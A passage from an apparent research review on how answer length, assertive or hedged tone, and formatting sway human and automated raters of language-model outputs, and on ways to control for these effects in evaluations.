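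All of these tests used reward models or other software as the judge. The method should also work with people, since Reber and colleagues note that their result holds for a judge who compares two responses. Raters would then see the two rewritten texts, so they would be judging prose that a language model had polished twice, not the answers users get. An easy extra check is to have raters compare some originals with their twice-rewritten versions. Both versions have the same level of the attribute, so if raters clearly prefer one, the rewriting changed something else they care about.

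RATE also gives a reason to distrust correlations. For several leading reward models, simply comparing the scores of long and short responses suggested a much larger effect of length than RATE estimated.

### Lawyers and longer answers

*JudgmentBench* provides the most informative human test of length, although it was designed to compare two ways of asking experts for their judgement. In the study, 51 practising lawyers with a median of 10 years' experience judged answers to 30 tasks of the kind large law firms bill for, such as revising an indemnification clause or drafting questions for potential jurors. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three answers to each task, with instructions to make one excellent, one good and one intermediate on six dimensions, including analytical depth, precision and completeness. For each task, a lawyer either compared the three answers in pairs or scored each one against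 a rubric that other legal experts had written.

In the pairwise comparisons, the lawyers chose the answer from the higher quality level 66.9% of the time. The higher-level answer scored higher on the rubric only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. The 95% interval for the difference is 6.7 to 18.6 points. Pairwise comparison was also quicker, with a median of 1.9 minutes per judgement compared with 4.7 for rubric scoring.

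The apparent advantage of pairwise comparison may reflect a preference for longer answers, because the better answer was almost always the longer one. The excellent answers were typically twice as long as the intermediate ones. The original pairs therefore have too little overlap in length between better and worse answers to show whether raters were responding to quality or length.

If lawyers rewarded every extra word, the better answer should have won more often when it was much longer. It won 64.0% of the time in the quarter of pairs with the smallest length gaps (3 to 337 words) and 65.7% in the quarter with the largest (962 to 3,171 words). The lawyers may have been influenced by which answer was longer but not by how much, or length may not have mattered to them at all.

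To test whether length had swayed the lawyers, the researchers brought back 12 of them and reversed the length gap between the answers. They kept each excellent answer and had Claude write a new weaker answer that was longer than the excellent one by as much as the old weaker answer had been shorter. If the excellent answer had 1,000 words and the old weaker one had 700, for example, the target for the new one was 1,300. They accepted the first complete attempt that came within 5% of the target and was longer than the excellent answer. Each lawyer then judged new versions of pairs they had judged before, in random order.

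| Comparison | Judgements | Excellent answer wins, original pair | Excellent answer wins, lengths reversed | Drop in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent against intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% | 31.7 (14.6 to 46.9) |
| Excellent against good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% | 19.2 (4.3 to 33.8) |
| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% | 26.7 (11.3 to 41.1) |

With the lengths reversed, the lawyers picked the supposedly weaker answer more often than the excellent one. So length, or something that comes with it, had a large effect on their choices.

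A simple model splits the original advantage into two parts. L is the part that goes with being longer, and Q is whatever else makes the excellent answer win. Reversing the lengths changes the sign of L and leaves Q alone:

Before: 50 + Q + L = 70.3

After: 50 + Q − L = 43.7

Subtracting one equation from the other gives L = 13.3 points, and adding them gives Q = 7.0. The excellent answers beat chance by 20.3 points, and 13.3 of those points, or about 66%, were associated with length. Under this model, the excellent answer would have won 57.0% of the time if the two answers had been equally long.

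The intervals are wide, at 5.7 to 20.5 points for L and 0.7 to 13.2 for Q. The share of the advantage that remains without length could be anywhere from 5.8% to 56.5%. These ranges are probably too narrow, because the calculation accounts for differences between the 12 lawyers but not for the likely similarity of judgements on the same task.

The small gap between the 57.0% for pairwise comparison and the 54.2% for rubrics doesn't show that pairwise comparison has hardly any advantage once length is equal. The rubric scores came from the original answers, where the better one was nearly always longer, and nobody has corrected them for length. The two figures also come from different sets of judgements.

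The 13.3 points aren't a pure measure of bias either, because the old and new versions of the weaker answer differ in more than length. Claude wrote the longer version from scratch, and longer legal answers often cover more edge cases and include more analysis. Suppose the extra substance was worth *d* points to the weaker answer. Its rival's win rate after the reversal would then be 50 + Q − d − L, and the formula would give L + d/2 for length and Q − d/2 for everything else. If *d* was 5 points, the true figures would be 10.8 for length and 9.5 for everything else. If writing to a word target produced waffle that the lawyers disliked, the formula would instead understate the effect of length and overstate the rest.

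The model also assumes that an excellent answer gains exactly as much from being longer than the other answer as it loses from being shorter. But an excellent answer might gain little from extra length, because its quality is already obvious, and lose a lot when it looks thin beside a longer one.

A better-controlled follow-up would pad the weaker answers and have a non-voting lawyer confirm that the padding added no analysis. It would also include some pairs of equal length, to replace the model-based estimate of 57.0% with a direct measurement. Repeating some of the original pairs unchanged would show how much lawyers' choices vary between sessions regardless of padding.

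Broukhim and colleagues had half of their participants read the answers and the other half hear a synthetic voice speak the same words. Longer answers got higher ratings in both groups, but the association was stronger among readers, by 1.53 points (95% interval 0.03 to 3.02). Content alone can't explain the difference, because it was identical for both groups. Long answers may look more impressive on a page than they sound aloud. Or listeners may take in less of a long answer, in which case the readers' higher ratings reflect substance.

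### Assertive answers and missed errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* reports the founding experiment on tone. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. They varied the tone with a preamble, an instruction added to the request and hidden from raters. One preamble asked for answers that were "cautious, defensive and uncertain", and another asked for authoritative, assertive and persuasive answers. Two more asked for simple or complex language. The models produced 1,500 answers, including those written without these preambles.

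Three separate groups of crowdworkers then judged the answers. One group gave overall scores from 1 to 5, another marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and how complex each answer was. Hosking and his co-authors had good reason to keep the groups apart, because in an earlier part of the study, people who checked for errors before giving an overall score gave scores that followed those errors more closely. The ratings of assertiveness and complexity confirmed that the preambles worked, but answers in simple language also came across as less assertive, so the preambles didn't completely separate the two attributes.

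The preambles changed more than tone. The cautious one raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and the answers it did produce tended to be shorter, with fewer facts to get wrong. If the crowdworkers had reported fewer errors in some group of answers, that alone would not have shown whether tone had swayed them or the answers were simply better. The authors therefore checked 300 answers themselves for each type of error. Leaving out refusals, they got these rates of factual error:

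| Preamble | Answers with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | According to the authors |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, which contained the most. They had been told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, so they either skipped this step when an answer sounded sure or did it badly. The pattern was similar for errors in which an answer misrepresented the request. The authors found these in 19.3% of assertive answers and 14.6% of cautious ones, while the crowdworkers reported them in 2.6% and 8.5%. Spotting these errors requires only the text on the screen, so the effort of looking things up can't fully explain why the crowdworkers missed errors.

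The difference is large, but the authors calculated their rates from only 300 answers across five conditions, or about 60 per condition, and fewer after refusals. They also knew what they were testing, and they concede that their labels are not strictly unbiased. Their finding that assertive answers got higher overall scores (a correlation of 0.68) is even weaker evidence because, as they point out, good answers may come across as more assertive.

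Hosking and his co-authors also tested for a halo effect, in which a general impression of an answer influences judgements of its particular qualities. They showed raters "distractors", answers that the same model had written for different prompts. A distractor is off topic but no more likely than any other answer to be false or to contradict itself, and the instructions told raters to judge facts regardless of the request. The raters correctly marked distractors down for relevance, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them. Accuracy ratings can therefore reflect a rater's general opinion of the answer, so a researcher testing whether tone hides errors needs a way to check for errors that doesn't rely on the raters.

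### Hedging and confidence in newer studies

Human studies from 2025 and 2026 broadly support the link between hedging and doubt, but their results are mixed on whether sounding very sure helps an answer. They measured error reports, beliefs and trust, not pairwise votes, so their results may not apply to a voting site.

Park and colleagues showed each of 800 people one picture of a social situation, with an AI system's reasoning about whether something in it was morally wrong. Some of the reasoning lacked a step, contradicted itself or included an invented detail. Participants reported an error in 50.4% of cases when the wording was hedged, 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident. Their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system barely changed. Trust averaged 2.56 on a seven-point scale for hedged wording and 2.70 for both neutral and confident wording.

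These percentages appear to include reasoning with no planted error. Participants reported errors in 39.4%, 69.0% and 66.3% of the three kinds of flawed reasoning, an average of 58%, which is well above the figure for any tone. So some of the drop may come from fewer false alarms. The study is fairly good evidence that confident wording makes people less ready to report an error, but weaker evidence on whether it makes them worse at telling sound reasoning from flawed.

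In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) studied persuasion by asking 304 people how likely a factual claim was to be true, or how far they agreed with an opinion, before and after they saw an AI system's answer. Everyone saw hedged, neutral and confident answers.

| Measure | Hedged | Neutral | Confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants reporting an error (Park and colleagues) | 50.4% | 47.0% | 40.5% |
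| Average move toward the AI system's view, in points on a 100-point scale (Wu and colleagues) | 10.6 | 15.6 | 13.2 |

Neutral answers shifted people's views most, followed by confident answers and then hedged ones. Only neutral answers made people more likely to change sides than hedged answers did. In this experiment, hedging made an answer less persuasive, but words like "undoubtedly" made it no more persuasive than a plain statement. In the study by Park and colleagues, by contrast, most of the change came between neutral and confident wording.

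The designs may explain the disagreement. Park and colleagues showed each participant a single explanation, so participants had nothing to compare its tone with. Wu and colleagues showed each participant 24 answers, and an emphatic answer may have sounded like overselling after several plain ones. The tasks differ too. People have their own views on whether an act is wrong, which could be why tone didn't change their agreement, but they were unsure about many of the factual claims.

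Being swayed sometimes helped people reach the correct view. In Wu and colleagues' fact-checking task, the AI system was always right, and the share of people who held the correct view rose from 63.3% to 80.0% after they saw its answer. Hedging a correct answer therefore made it less useful.

Hedges can also tell people something they need to know. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which 210 people read a conversation about a puzzle and judged whether a "Worker" had placed the right piece. In most conditions, they couldn't see the board. The Worker was right about 36% of the pieces, but people who read a generic reply rated correctness at 77.6 out of 100. The rating fell to 67.3 when the reply described the piece and to 56.1 when it was hedged.

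The hedged replies helped people tell right placements from wrong ones. People who saw these replies rated right placements 27.7 points higher than wrong ones, about the same as people who could see the board (26.6). With generic replies there was no difference. In an exploratory "self-hedged" condition, the replies sounded just as unsure, but the difference was only 8.8 points. Apparently an unsure tone doesn't help much by itself, and hedges have to give information about what is likely to be wrong.

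Other ways of communicating uncertainty have mixed effects. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were more confident in their own decisions when the AI system's certainty was high, by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. But participants in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) were least confident in an AI system's answers when they saw no uncertainty information (3.24 out of 5), and most confident when a display marked uncertainty at the study's "relation level" (3.52). That display also showed more of the reasoning, which may have reassured them. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites earlier work in which people's reactions to a verbal hedge depended heavily on its phrasing. A test that compares one hedged sentence with one confident sentence may therefore measure the effect of those particular wordings more than the effect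 of hedging in general.

Evidence on the length of explanations is much weaker. Wu and colleagues also varied how detailed the answers were, and detailed ones moved beliefs by an extra 3.72 points (standard error 1.16). But the detailed answers had at least two sources, two facts and two statistics, while the others had one source, one fact and at most one statistic. The added evidence, rather than a bias toward length, could therefore explain the difference. A search of human studies from 2025 and 2026 found none that lengthened an explanation without adding content.

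### Formatting

Formatting can be removed without changing the words, but a brief search found no experiments in which people judged the same words with and without markdown, the simple code that produces bold type, headings and lists. The counterfactual study *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* examines list structure, among other attributes, but changes it by rewriting the text.

The closest substitute is a statistical estimate from people's choices between different responses. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) estimates that a user with average tastes would pick a response with a table over an otherwise identical one without it 54% of the time, and a response with a perfect accuracy score over one that scored 7 out of 10 only 57% of the time. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a table is worth roughly half as much as those three points of accuracy. But the "otherwise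 identical" comparison is calculated, not observed. If responses with tables also tended to be better organised in ways the model didn't measure, the estimated effect of a table would include the effect of that organisation.

An estimated 42% of users prefer the response without the table and 46% dislike emoji, while only 9% prefer shorter responses. Because tastes in formatting are so divided, the missing experiment could find an average effect near zero even if formatting decided many individual votes. Researchers would need to give each rater several pairs of responses to distinguish people who consistently want plain text from people who don't care.

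## Equalising the responses before raters see them

If raters reward length or formatting, an evaluator can show them answers that hardly differ in either. The options, roughly from least to most intrusive, are to show every answer in the same plain format, keep only pairs of similar length, give every model the same length budget, or rewrite both answers into one style.

### Plain text or a single template

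A program can strip the codes for bold type, headings and bullets from both answers, delete the emojis, and show the remaining text in one font. This keeps every word and prevents any model from gaining votes through its layout, but it damages answers whose layout carried meaning. A table without its columns becomes a string of numbers, and five bullet points without bullets can read like five unfinished sentences. Stripping therefore hurts a model that writes in bullets more than one that writes in paragraphs.

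Some evaluators also count layout as quality. Under the guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset of human comparisons, raters who see two correct answers should prefer one that is significantly clearer or better formatted. Converting responses to plain text would remove part of what those raters are supposed to judge. A template is a compromise that might keep tables and numbered steps but drop bold type, headings and emojis.

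Displaying responses as raw Markdown leaves differences in formatting visible to raters. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), raters worked through 450 comparisons in spreadsheets that showed the answers this way, and were told not to let the asterisks and other markers influence them. Heavily formatted answers look cluttered in that display, so a bias towards formatting might become a bias against it.

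To check whether removing formatting does damage, an evaluator can randomly assign raters to see the same pairs with or without it, then read the pairs whose verdict changed. The software isn't hard to build. The rating page in *MDEval* (2025), a study of how well models use Markdown, already has a button that switches between the raw and formatted versions.

### Keeping only pairs of similar length

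Selecting matched pairs, which are different answers of about the same length, leaves each answer as the model wrote it. ByteDance Seed's *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a commercial example. To train a reward model for a system that answers questions about images and video, the developers sampled answers from their own models and filtered them for balanced length, among other things, before choosing which ones annotators would rank. The stated aim was a diverse set of answers, and the report gives no length threshold, sample size or measured effect for this step.

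Matching uses up a lot of pairs. Take the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two lengths, which is 0 when they are equal. Suppose it follows a normal distribution around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so that in about a third of pairs one answer is at least 1.65 times as long as the other. If the evaluator keeps only pairs in which the longer answer is at most 1.1 times the length of the shorter, the share that survives is

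P(|log ratio| ≤ ln 1.1) = 2Φ(0.095 / 0.5) − 1 ≈ 0.15

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. About 15% of pairs survive, so each usable pair needs between six and seven candidates. The cost falls with a looser rule and rises steeply when one model is wordier than the other.

| Longer answer is at most | Pairs kept, models equally wordy | Pairs kept, one model typically writes twice as much |
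|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times the shorter | 15% (6.6 candidates per pair) | 6% (17) |
| 1.2 times | 28% (3.5) | 11% (8.8) |
| 1.5 times | 58% (1.7) | 27% (3.7) |

Filtering these candidates before raters see them saves rater time. An evaluator needs about 780 independent votes to have an 80% chance of telling a 55% win rate from an even split. With the 1.1 rule and equally wordy models, that takes about 5,200 candidate pairs, but raters judge only the 780 that pass the filter. At 1.9 minutes each, the median for the lawyers in *JudgmentBench*, they need about 25 hours. An evaluator who matches after the vote needs judgements on all 5,200 pairs, which take about 165 hours.

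In *SAGA*, Fakharzadehjahromy, Wiman and colleagues (2026) checked the effect of length after the vote. They trained language models to write more grammatical Nordic languages, then had native speakers compare sentence endings from the trained and original models. The trained models wrote longer endings, averaging 16.4 words against 12.8 in Icelandic and 13.0 against 10.2 in Danish. To see whether this explained their success, the researchers looked separately at pairs in which the trained model's ending was not longer. Excluding ties, the trained model won 77% of votes in the 19 such Icelandic pairs, compared with 78% in all 48, and 76% in the 14 such Danish pairs, compared with 70% in all 42.

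A preference for longer text can't explain why an ending won when it wasn't longer than the other one, so the result is evidence that length isn't the whole explanation. But it doesn't estimate the preference at equal length, because the "not longer" endings include some that were much shorter. The subsets are also so small that, if each pair counts as one observation, these percentages could be off by about 20 points either way. Selection is also a problem, because when the original model wrote the longer ending, it may have been rambling or repetitive, and the speakers may have voted against that.

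Selecting pairs in advance has a similar problem, because the pairs that remain aren't typical. Suppose half of the prompts are factual questions, where the log length ratio has a standard deviation of 0.2, and half are open-ended requests, where it is 0.8. The 1.1 rule keeps 37% of the factual pairs and 9% of the open-ended ones, so factual questions make up 79% of the matched set. Models of average length are also matched more often than very terse or very wordy ones. The answers kept from a wordy model will be unusually short for it, perhaps because there was little to say.

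Evaluators should therefore compare the prompts and models in the matched set with those in the full set. They can give more weight to under-represented prompts, but if no open-ended pairs remain after matching, the data lack overlap and there is nothing to reweight.

Responses of equal length can also differ in how much information they contain. In *When More Words Say Less*, Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss (2026) had GPT-4o-mini lengthen short, human-written image captions in two ways. One version added details from other people's captions of the same image. The other said the same thing in more words, for example by describing girls playing a video game as "engaged in the activity of" playing one. When 30 people compared versions of matched length, they clearly preferred the more detailed one (p < 0.001). Differences in word frequency and readability didn't explain the preference.

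Raters rewarded substance once length was equal, which suits an evaluator who wants them to. But an evaluator who wants to measure only accuracy also has to control for how much information each answer contains for its length. They can check this by having someone count the separate claims in a sample of matched answers.

### The same length budget for every model

A length limit avoids discarding pairs. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, instructed all 21 of their models to stay within 50 words, partly to keep length from distorting the ratings and partly to reduce the burden on participants. They then collected ratings from 1,500 people in 8,011 conversations.

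The length budget probably helped less than Kirk and colleagues had hoped. More than half of the responses that Chen and colleagues analysed exceeded it, and Kirk and colleagues found that longer responses still got higher ratings.

Answers that stay within the same upper limit can still differ in length. Under a 300-word limit, one model may write 290 words and another 120. *LIFEBench* (2025), a test of whether models write to a requested length, found that nearly all of them did well on "at most" instructions, even with limits of 16,384 and 32,768 words, but a single paragraph can satisfy such an instruction. A range such as 250 to 300 words is stricter, but it encourages models to pad answers that would otherwise be shorter. With either kind of limit, evaluators should report the lengths that each model produced.

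The wording of the length budget also matters. Kapur and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini several length instructions for describing images, then used software to rank how well each description singled out its image among 5,000. Descriptions written under a 200-character limit ranked about ten places lower than equally long ones written under an instruction to be as concise as possible. The researchers suggest that a hard limit leads to arbitrary cuts, while a request for conciseness lets the model choose what to keep. The instruction explained only about 1% of the variation in rank, but that could still matter in a close comparison.

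A bigger worry is that a length budget penalises models that need longer responses. In *EmPO*, Sotolar, Formanek and colleagues (2024) trained a model to reply with empathy and compared it with a baseline, Zephyr-7B, that lacked this training. The baseline's replies averaged 152 characters and the trained model's 63. Because the researchers expected raters to prefer longer replies, they added a second version of the baseline that was told to be brief and had its output capped. Its replies averaged 75 characters. This control is also applied before the replies are generated, but it constrains only one of the models. People with a background in psychology or social work then rated replies to 135 dialogues on four aspects of empathy, with three raters for each reply.

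The full-length baseline beat the trained model by 0.17 to 0.70 standard deviations, depending on the aspect. With the shortened baseline, no difference was larger than 0.25 in either direction. So most of the baseline's lead depended on its longer replies.

The lead may not have been a bias. Raters scored the baseline 0.30 to 0.45 standard deviations lower when its replies were shortened, but shortening also changed what it wrote. Across the 2,540 test dialogues, the share of distinct replies fell from 99.6% to 91.6%. With less room, the model apparently fell back on stock phrases, which deserve a lower score for empathy. The shortened comparison is the right one for an app that shows one-line replies. For other uses, evaluators could try two or three length limits and see whether the models' ranking changes.

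### Fitting the opponent to the answer

Hu and colleagues control the length of the reference answers only. They adapted AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with reference answers by GPT-4, which average 364 words. For AdapAlpaca, their version, GPT-4 wrote five new references for each prompt, one in each 200-word range from 0–200 to 800–1,000 words. The tested model has no length limit, and AdapAlpaca pairs each of its answers with the reference from the same range before the vote.

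AlpacaEval normally uses an automated judge, but Hu and colleagues also ran a human study with 25 people from the tech industry who knew language models well. They divided the 805 pairs into eight parts and gave each part to five people. The tested models had instructions to be either concise or detailed.

| Tested answers | Human win rate against the original reference | Against the reference in the same length range |
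|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, concise | 10.8% | 29.6% |
| GPT-4, detailed | 61.6% | 56.0% |
| Llama3-70B, concise | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama3-70B, detailed | 46.1% | 42.0% |
| Qwen1.5-72B, concise | 9.2% | 8.6% |
| Qwen1.5-72B, detailed | 45.5% | 40.0% |

The GPT-4 rows are the most informative because the same model wrote both sides. Matching closed a little under half of the gap to 50% for both the concise and the detailed answers. The remaining gap can't reflect a difference in ability. Some of it may be content that the model left out when told to be concise, but some may still be length, because the ranges are wide. The references in the 0–200 range average 146 words, so a 70-word answer would be compared with one about twice as long. One answer can also be nearly double the length of the other in the 200–400 range. A rule based on the ratio of the lengths would be tighter.

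For the other two models, using a shorter competing answer made almost no difference to how well the concise answers did. They seem to have lost for reasons other than length, or at least for reasons this kind of matching doesn't remove.

AdapAlpaca also complicates rankings, because a terse model and a wordy one are no longer compared with the same reference answers. If GPT-4 writes better 500-word answers than 150-word ones, the terse model is compared with weaker references. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes the references keep their quality as their length changes.

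They argue that fixing length in advance is more reliable than correcting for it afterwards. Their evidence is that the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval gave the concise GPT-4 answers a win rate of 35.2%, while human raters gave them 10.8%. This comparison is unfair because the raters saw answers of unequal length. It is better to compare the corrected figure with the human win rate for answers of matched length, which was 29.6%, only 5.6 points away. The gap is larger for a third set of GPT-4 answers, written to be both detailed and logical, where the corrected figure is 49.4% and the matched human figure is 58.9%.

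### Rewriting both answers into one style

A language model can equalise length, formatting and tone at once by rewriting each answer as, say, 200 words of plain prose in a neutral tone. There seems to be no published study in which human raters compared answers rewritten this way, so the best evidence comes from rewriting done for other purposes.

*Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) reports how well test questions survived being rewritten into other formats. Three annotators judged that 97.8% of the rewrites kept the meaning and 91.7% kept the intended answer. If rewriting also damaged 8.3% of chatbot answers, both answers would be intact in only 84% of pairs. Raters would be unlikely to notice the damage, because the annotators found 99.7% of the rewrites clear and natural. A long answer also contains more claims than a test question,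 so the rewriting model has more chances to make a mistake.

The damage from rewriting may also favour one response. Correcting typos, as happened in the RATE experiments, helps the sloppier answer, and dropping a caveat hurts the denser one. The rewriting model may sometimes correct a factual error, and raters then credit the original model for getting it right.

People who will not vote on the pairs should therefore compare each rewrite with its original. *Mind the Style Gap* (2025) provides two five-point ratings for this, one for how well the style changed and one for how well the unrelated content survived. Separately counting factual errors before and after would catch any that the rewriter silently corrected. If either rewrite in a pair fails, the evaluator has to repair it or drop the pair. Dropping pairs brings back the selection problem, so the evaluator should report how many were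 lost for each model.

Another check is to show some of the original pairs to a separate group of raters. If their verdict on a pair differs from the verdict on its rewritten version, the rewriting may have removed a bias or a real difference in clarity, and someone has to read the pair to find out which.

### Making both answers sound equally sure

Tone is the riskiest attribute to equalise by rewriting, because the edit can misrepresent what the model conveyed even when it keeps every fact. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It states 70 answers plainly, of which 63 are right, and hedges the other 30, of which 15 are right. A user who relies on the plain statements will be misled 7 times. If an evaluator rewrites all the answers in a confident tone, raters will see 22 false statements presented as fact, about three times as many as the model made.

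Rewriting every response in a cautious tone is no better, because it makes all 78 of the model's correct answers sound unsure when the model hedged only 15 of them.

A milder edit would remove words like "definitely" and "undoubtedly" but keep "probably" and "I'm not sure". This cuts some empty emphasis without adding confidence, though the answers will still differ in tone. Another option is to state every claim plainly and show the model's confidence separately, in the same format for both answers, such as "fairly sure" or "unsure". But somebody has to decide which label fits "I think it may be", and raters may favour the surer label just as they favoured the surer wording. If the hedges are part of what the evaluation measures, it is safer to keep them and accept that tone will sway some votes.

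## Changing the question, the instructions or the raters' training

Evaluators can also leave the answers as they are and change what they ask of the raters. This avoids the damage that trimming and rewriting can do, and a new question is easy to add. But raters then have to correct for length, formatting and tone in their own judgments, and it is hard to check whether they have.

### Five ways to ask

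Suppose again that a user asks whether they can take ibuprofen for a headache. Answer A is 40 words long and squeezes in a warning for people who take blood thinners. Answer B runs to 200 words, mostly pleasantries, and has no warning. Here are five ways to ask a rater about them:

| Wording | What the rater has to do | What it aims to measure |
|---|---|---|
| "Which answer do you prefer?" | Form an overall impression, using any criteria | The total effect of each answer, including any reward for length |
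| "Which answer is better? Ignore length." | Notice how far length has swayed them and undo it | Preference without the reward for length |
| "If both answers were 100 words long, which would be better?" | Imagine two answers that don't exist | The controlled direct effect of content at 100 words |
| "Score each answer for correctness, then for verbosity." | Judge one quality at a time | Correctness, with verbosity recorded separately |
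| "The user takes blood thinners and wants fewer than 60 words. Which answer serves them better?" | Compare both answers with the stated needs | Usefulness to that user, including whether the length suits them |

The open question is the easiest to answer, but raters may interpret it differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Repeating the question won't reveal this if each rater applies their own meaning consistently. A rater's answers to open questions can also change over time. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a study in which people chose which of two answers they would prefer to receive. Ten of them judged some of the same pairs again three days later and favoured the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons.

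Raters told to "ignore length" must subtract its effect from their judgment without knowing how large that effect is. In the invented scores used earlier for this example, A scores 0.3 points and B scores 0.4, all of it from padding, so A gets 48% of the votes when raters are asked an open question. If raters remove the 0.4 points that came from padding, A gets 57%. If they remove half that amount, A gets 52%, and if they remove twice that amount, A gets 67%. The evaluator sees only the final percentage and can't tell how much the raters removed.

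The equal-length question is more precise, provided it names a length, because A's win rate is 57% at short lengths and 65% at long ones. But the rater has to guess what A would have added and what B would have cut. The rater is then doing the rewriting task from the previous section mentally, and no one can check the result. An evaluator who can produce real versions of equal length should show raters those instead.

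Stating the user's needs tells raters which length is best (the unknown γ in Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's model) and makes them mark down answers that are too long or too short, so length still affects their ratings. This suits a company that knows its users, but it can't show which AI model is more accurate regardless of length.

Some evaluators combine several of these wordings. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), six annotators read a description of a user and compared answers to coding prompts on seven dimensions, such as clarity and tone, before giving an overall preference. Their instructions said that correctness was not the criterion. The study didn't test whether they set correctness aside.

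### Evidence from a game

The most direct experiments on steering raters towards a chosen standard used a simple game instead of text. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) showed people two paths that a delivery vehicle had taken across a grid and asked them to choose one. The vehicle lost points for moving and gained points for outcomes such as reaching its destination. Because participants had learned these rules beforehand and the researchers knew what each path was worth, the researchers could check whether choices followed a particular standard.

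The two main standards were partial return, which is the number of points gained along the path, and regret, which measures how far the moves fell short of the best available ones. Winning the lottery has a higher partial return than losing it, but by the regret standard, buying the ticket was a mistake whether or not it won.

The researchers tried three ways of moving people towards each standard: showing them its value for both paths, teaching them to calculate it, and rewording the question. A control group saw the ordinary version each time.

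| Change | Standard | People (changed version / control) | Did choices move towards the standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the value | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Display the value | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Train raters | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Train raters | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Train raters, then switch to a new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
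| Train raters, then switch to a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | No |
| Reword the question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Slightly (p < 0.05) |
| Reword the question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Not significantly |

The control question was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices a little towards partial return. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect, perhaps because people's choices were already fairly close to the regret standard.

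In another version, tunnels sent the vehicle to random places, which separated the quality of a decision from its result. The researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to get people to consider where the vehicle ended up as well as the points gained on the way. With ten people per group, the wording had no significant effect in that direction, but it moved choices significantly towards regret. A reworded question can therefore change judgements in a way its writer didn't intend, so evaluators should try new wordings on pairs whose right answer they know.

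These results are more encouraging for training than for wording, but they come from a setting very different from judging chatbot answers. The groups used to test training and wording had only nine or ten people each. The significance tests also compared individual choices instead of people, so they give little indication of how much the results would differ with another nine people.

A bigger difference is that every path in the game has a known value. There is no such number for an essay's quality apart from its length, so an evaluator can't show raters one. Training is more practical. Before the real task, raters could practise on factual questions where a short answer is right and a long one is wrong, with feedback after each choice. The switch to a new game suggests that such training may not carry over when the standard is hard to apply. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating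 regret and then learning a second game tired people out.

Commercial projects already train their raters, but in ways that don't show what the training achieved. According to *HelpSteer3-Preference*, annotators for HelpSteer, an earlier dataset in the same series, took a course and joined the project only if they passed preliminary assignments. If they judged better than other people, the course or the selection could be the reason.

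### Why people may fail to ignore length

A brief search of preprints found no randomised experiment comparing the votes of raters told to ignore a text's length with those of raters given no such instruction. Some projects give similar instructions, such as the one that told raters to disregard raw Markdown symbols, but without a comparison group their effect is unknown. The best guide is older research in psychology.

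Wilson and Brekke (1994) argue in *Mental Contamination and Mental Correction* that to undo an unwanted influence on their judgement, people must notice it, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and be able to adjust their judgement by that amount. A rater told to ignore length knows that length might matter and probably wants to comply, but cannot tell whether a long answer seemed better because of its length or its content. The rater will therefore correct nothing if they see no influence, and may mark down a long answer that deserved to win if they suspect a large one.

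Courts face a similar problem when a judge tells jurors to disregard evidence they have already heard. Steblay and colleagues (2006) pooled dozens of experiments with mock jurors, people who read or watch a case and give a verdict for research. The evidence still influenced verdicts when jurors were told to disregard it, although they complied better when the judge gave a reason.

Whether people disregard something when told to seems to depend on the reason they are given. Kassin and Sommers (1997) had mock jurors consider a murder case that included an incriminating recording. Jurors largely disregarded the recording when the judge excluded it because it was hard to make out. They were more likely to convict when the judge excluded it because the police had obtained it illegally, which gave them a legal reason to ignore the recording but no reason to doubt it.

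Length is probably like the illegal recording, because raters have good reason to think it informative. In the legal tasks of *JudgmentBench*, the longer answer was nearly always the better one. Raters who are simply told to ignore length therefore have to discard a clue that is usually reliable. It might work better to explain why the clue is unreliable here, for example: "We have padded some of these answers, so a longer answer is no more likely to be correct." The explanation has to be true, and the jury studies only make it plausible that giving one would help.

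A simple experiment could test whether the instruction reduces the number of votes that padding adds. Raters would compare padded or unpadded answers with the same alternative answer, and half of the raters would see the instruction.

Testing whether an instruction to ignore length reduces the effect of padding would need many raters, which may explain why nobody seems to have done it. If padding adds 10 percentage points to an answer's win rate without the instruction and nothing with it, the evaluator needs about 800 independent votes in each of the four groups for an 80% chance of detecting the change. If the instruction only halves the effect, the evaluator needs about 3,100 votes per group, or some 12,500 in all. The evaluator should also include pairs in which the longer answer is better because it contains more, to check that raters haven't started marking answers down for being long.

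### Separate scales

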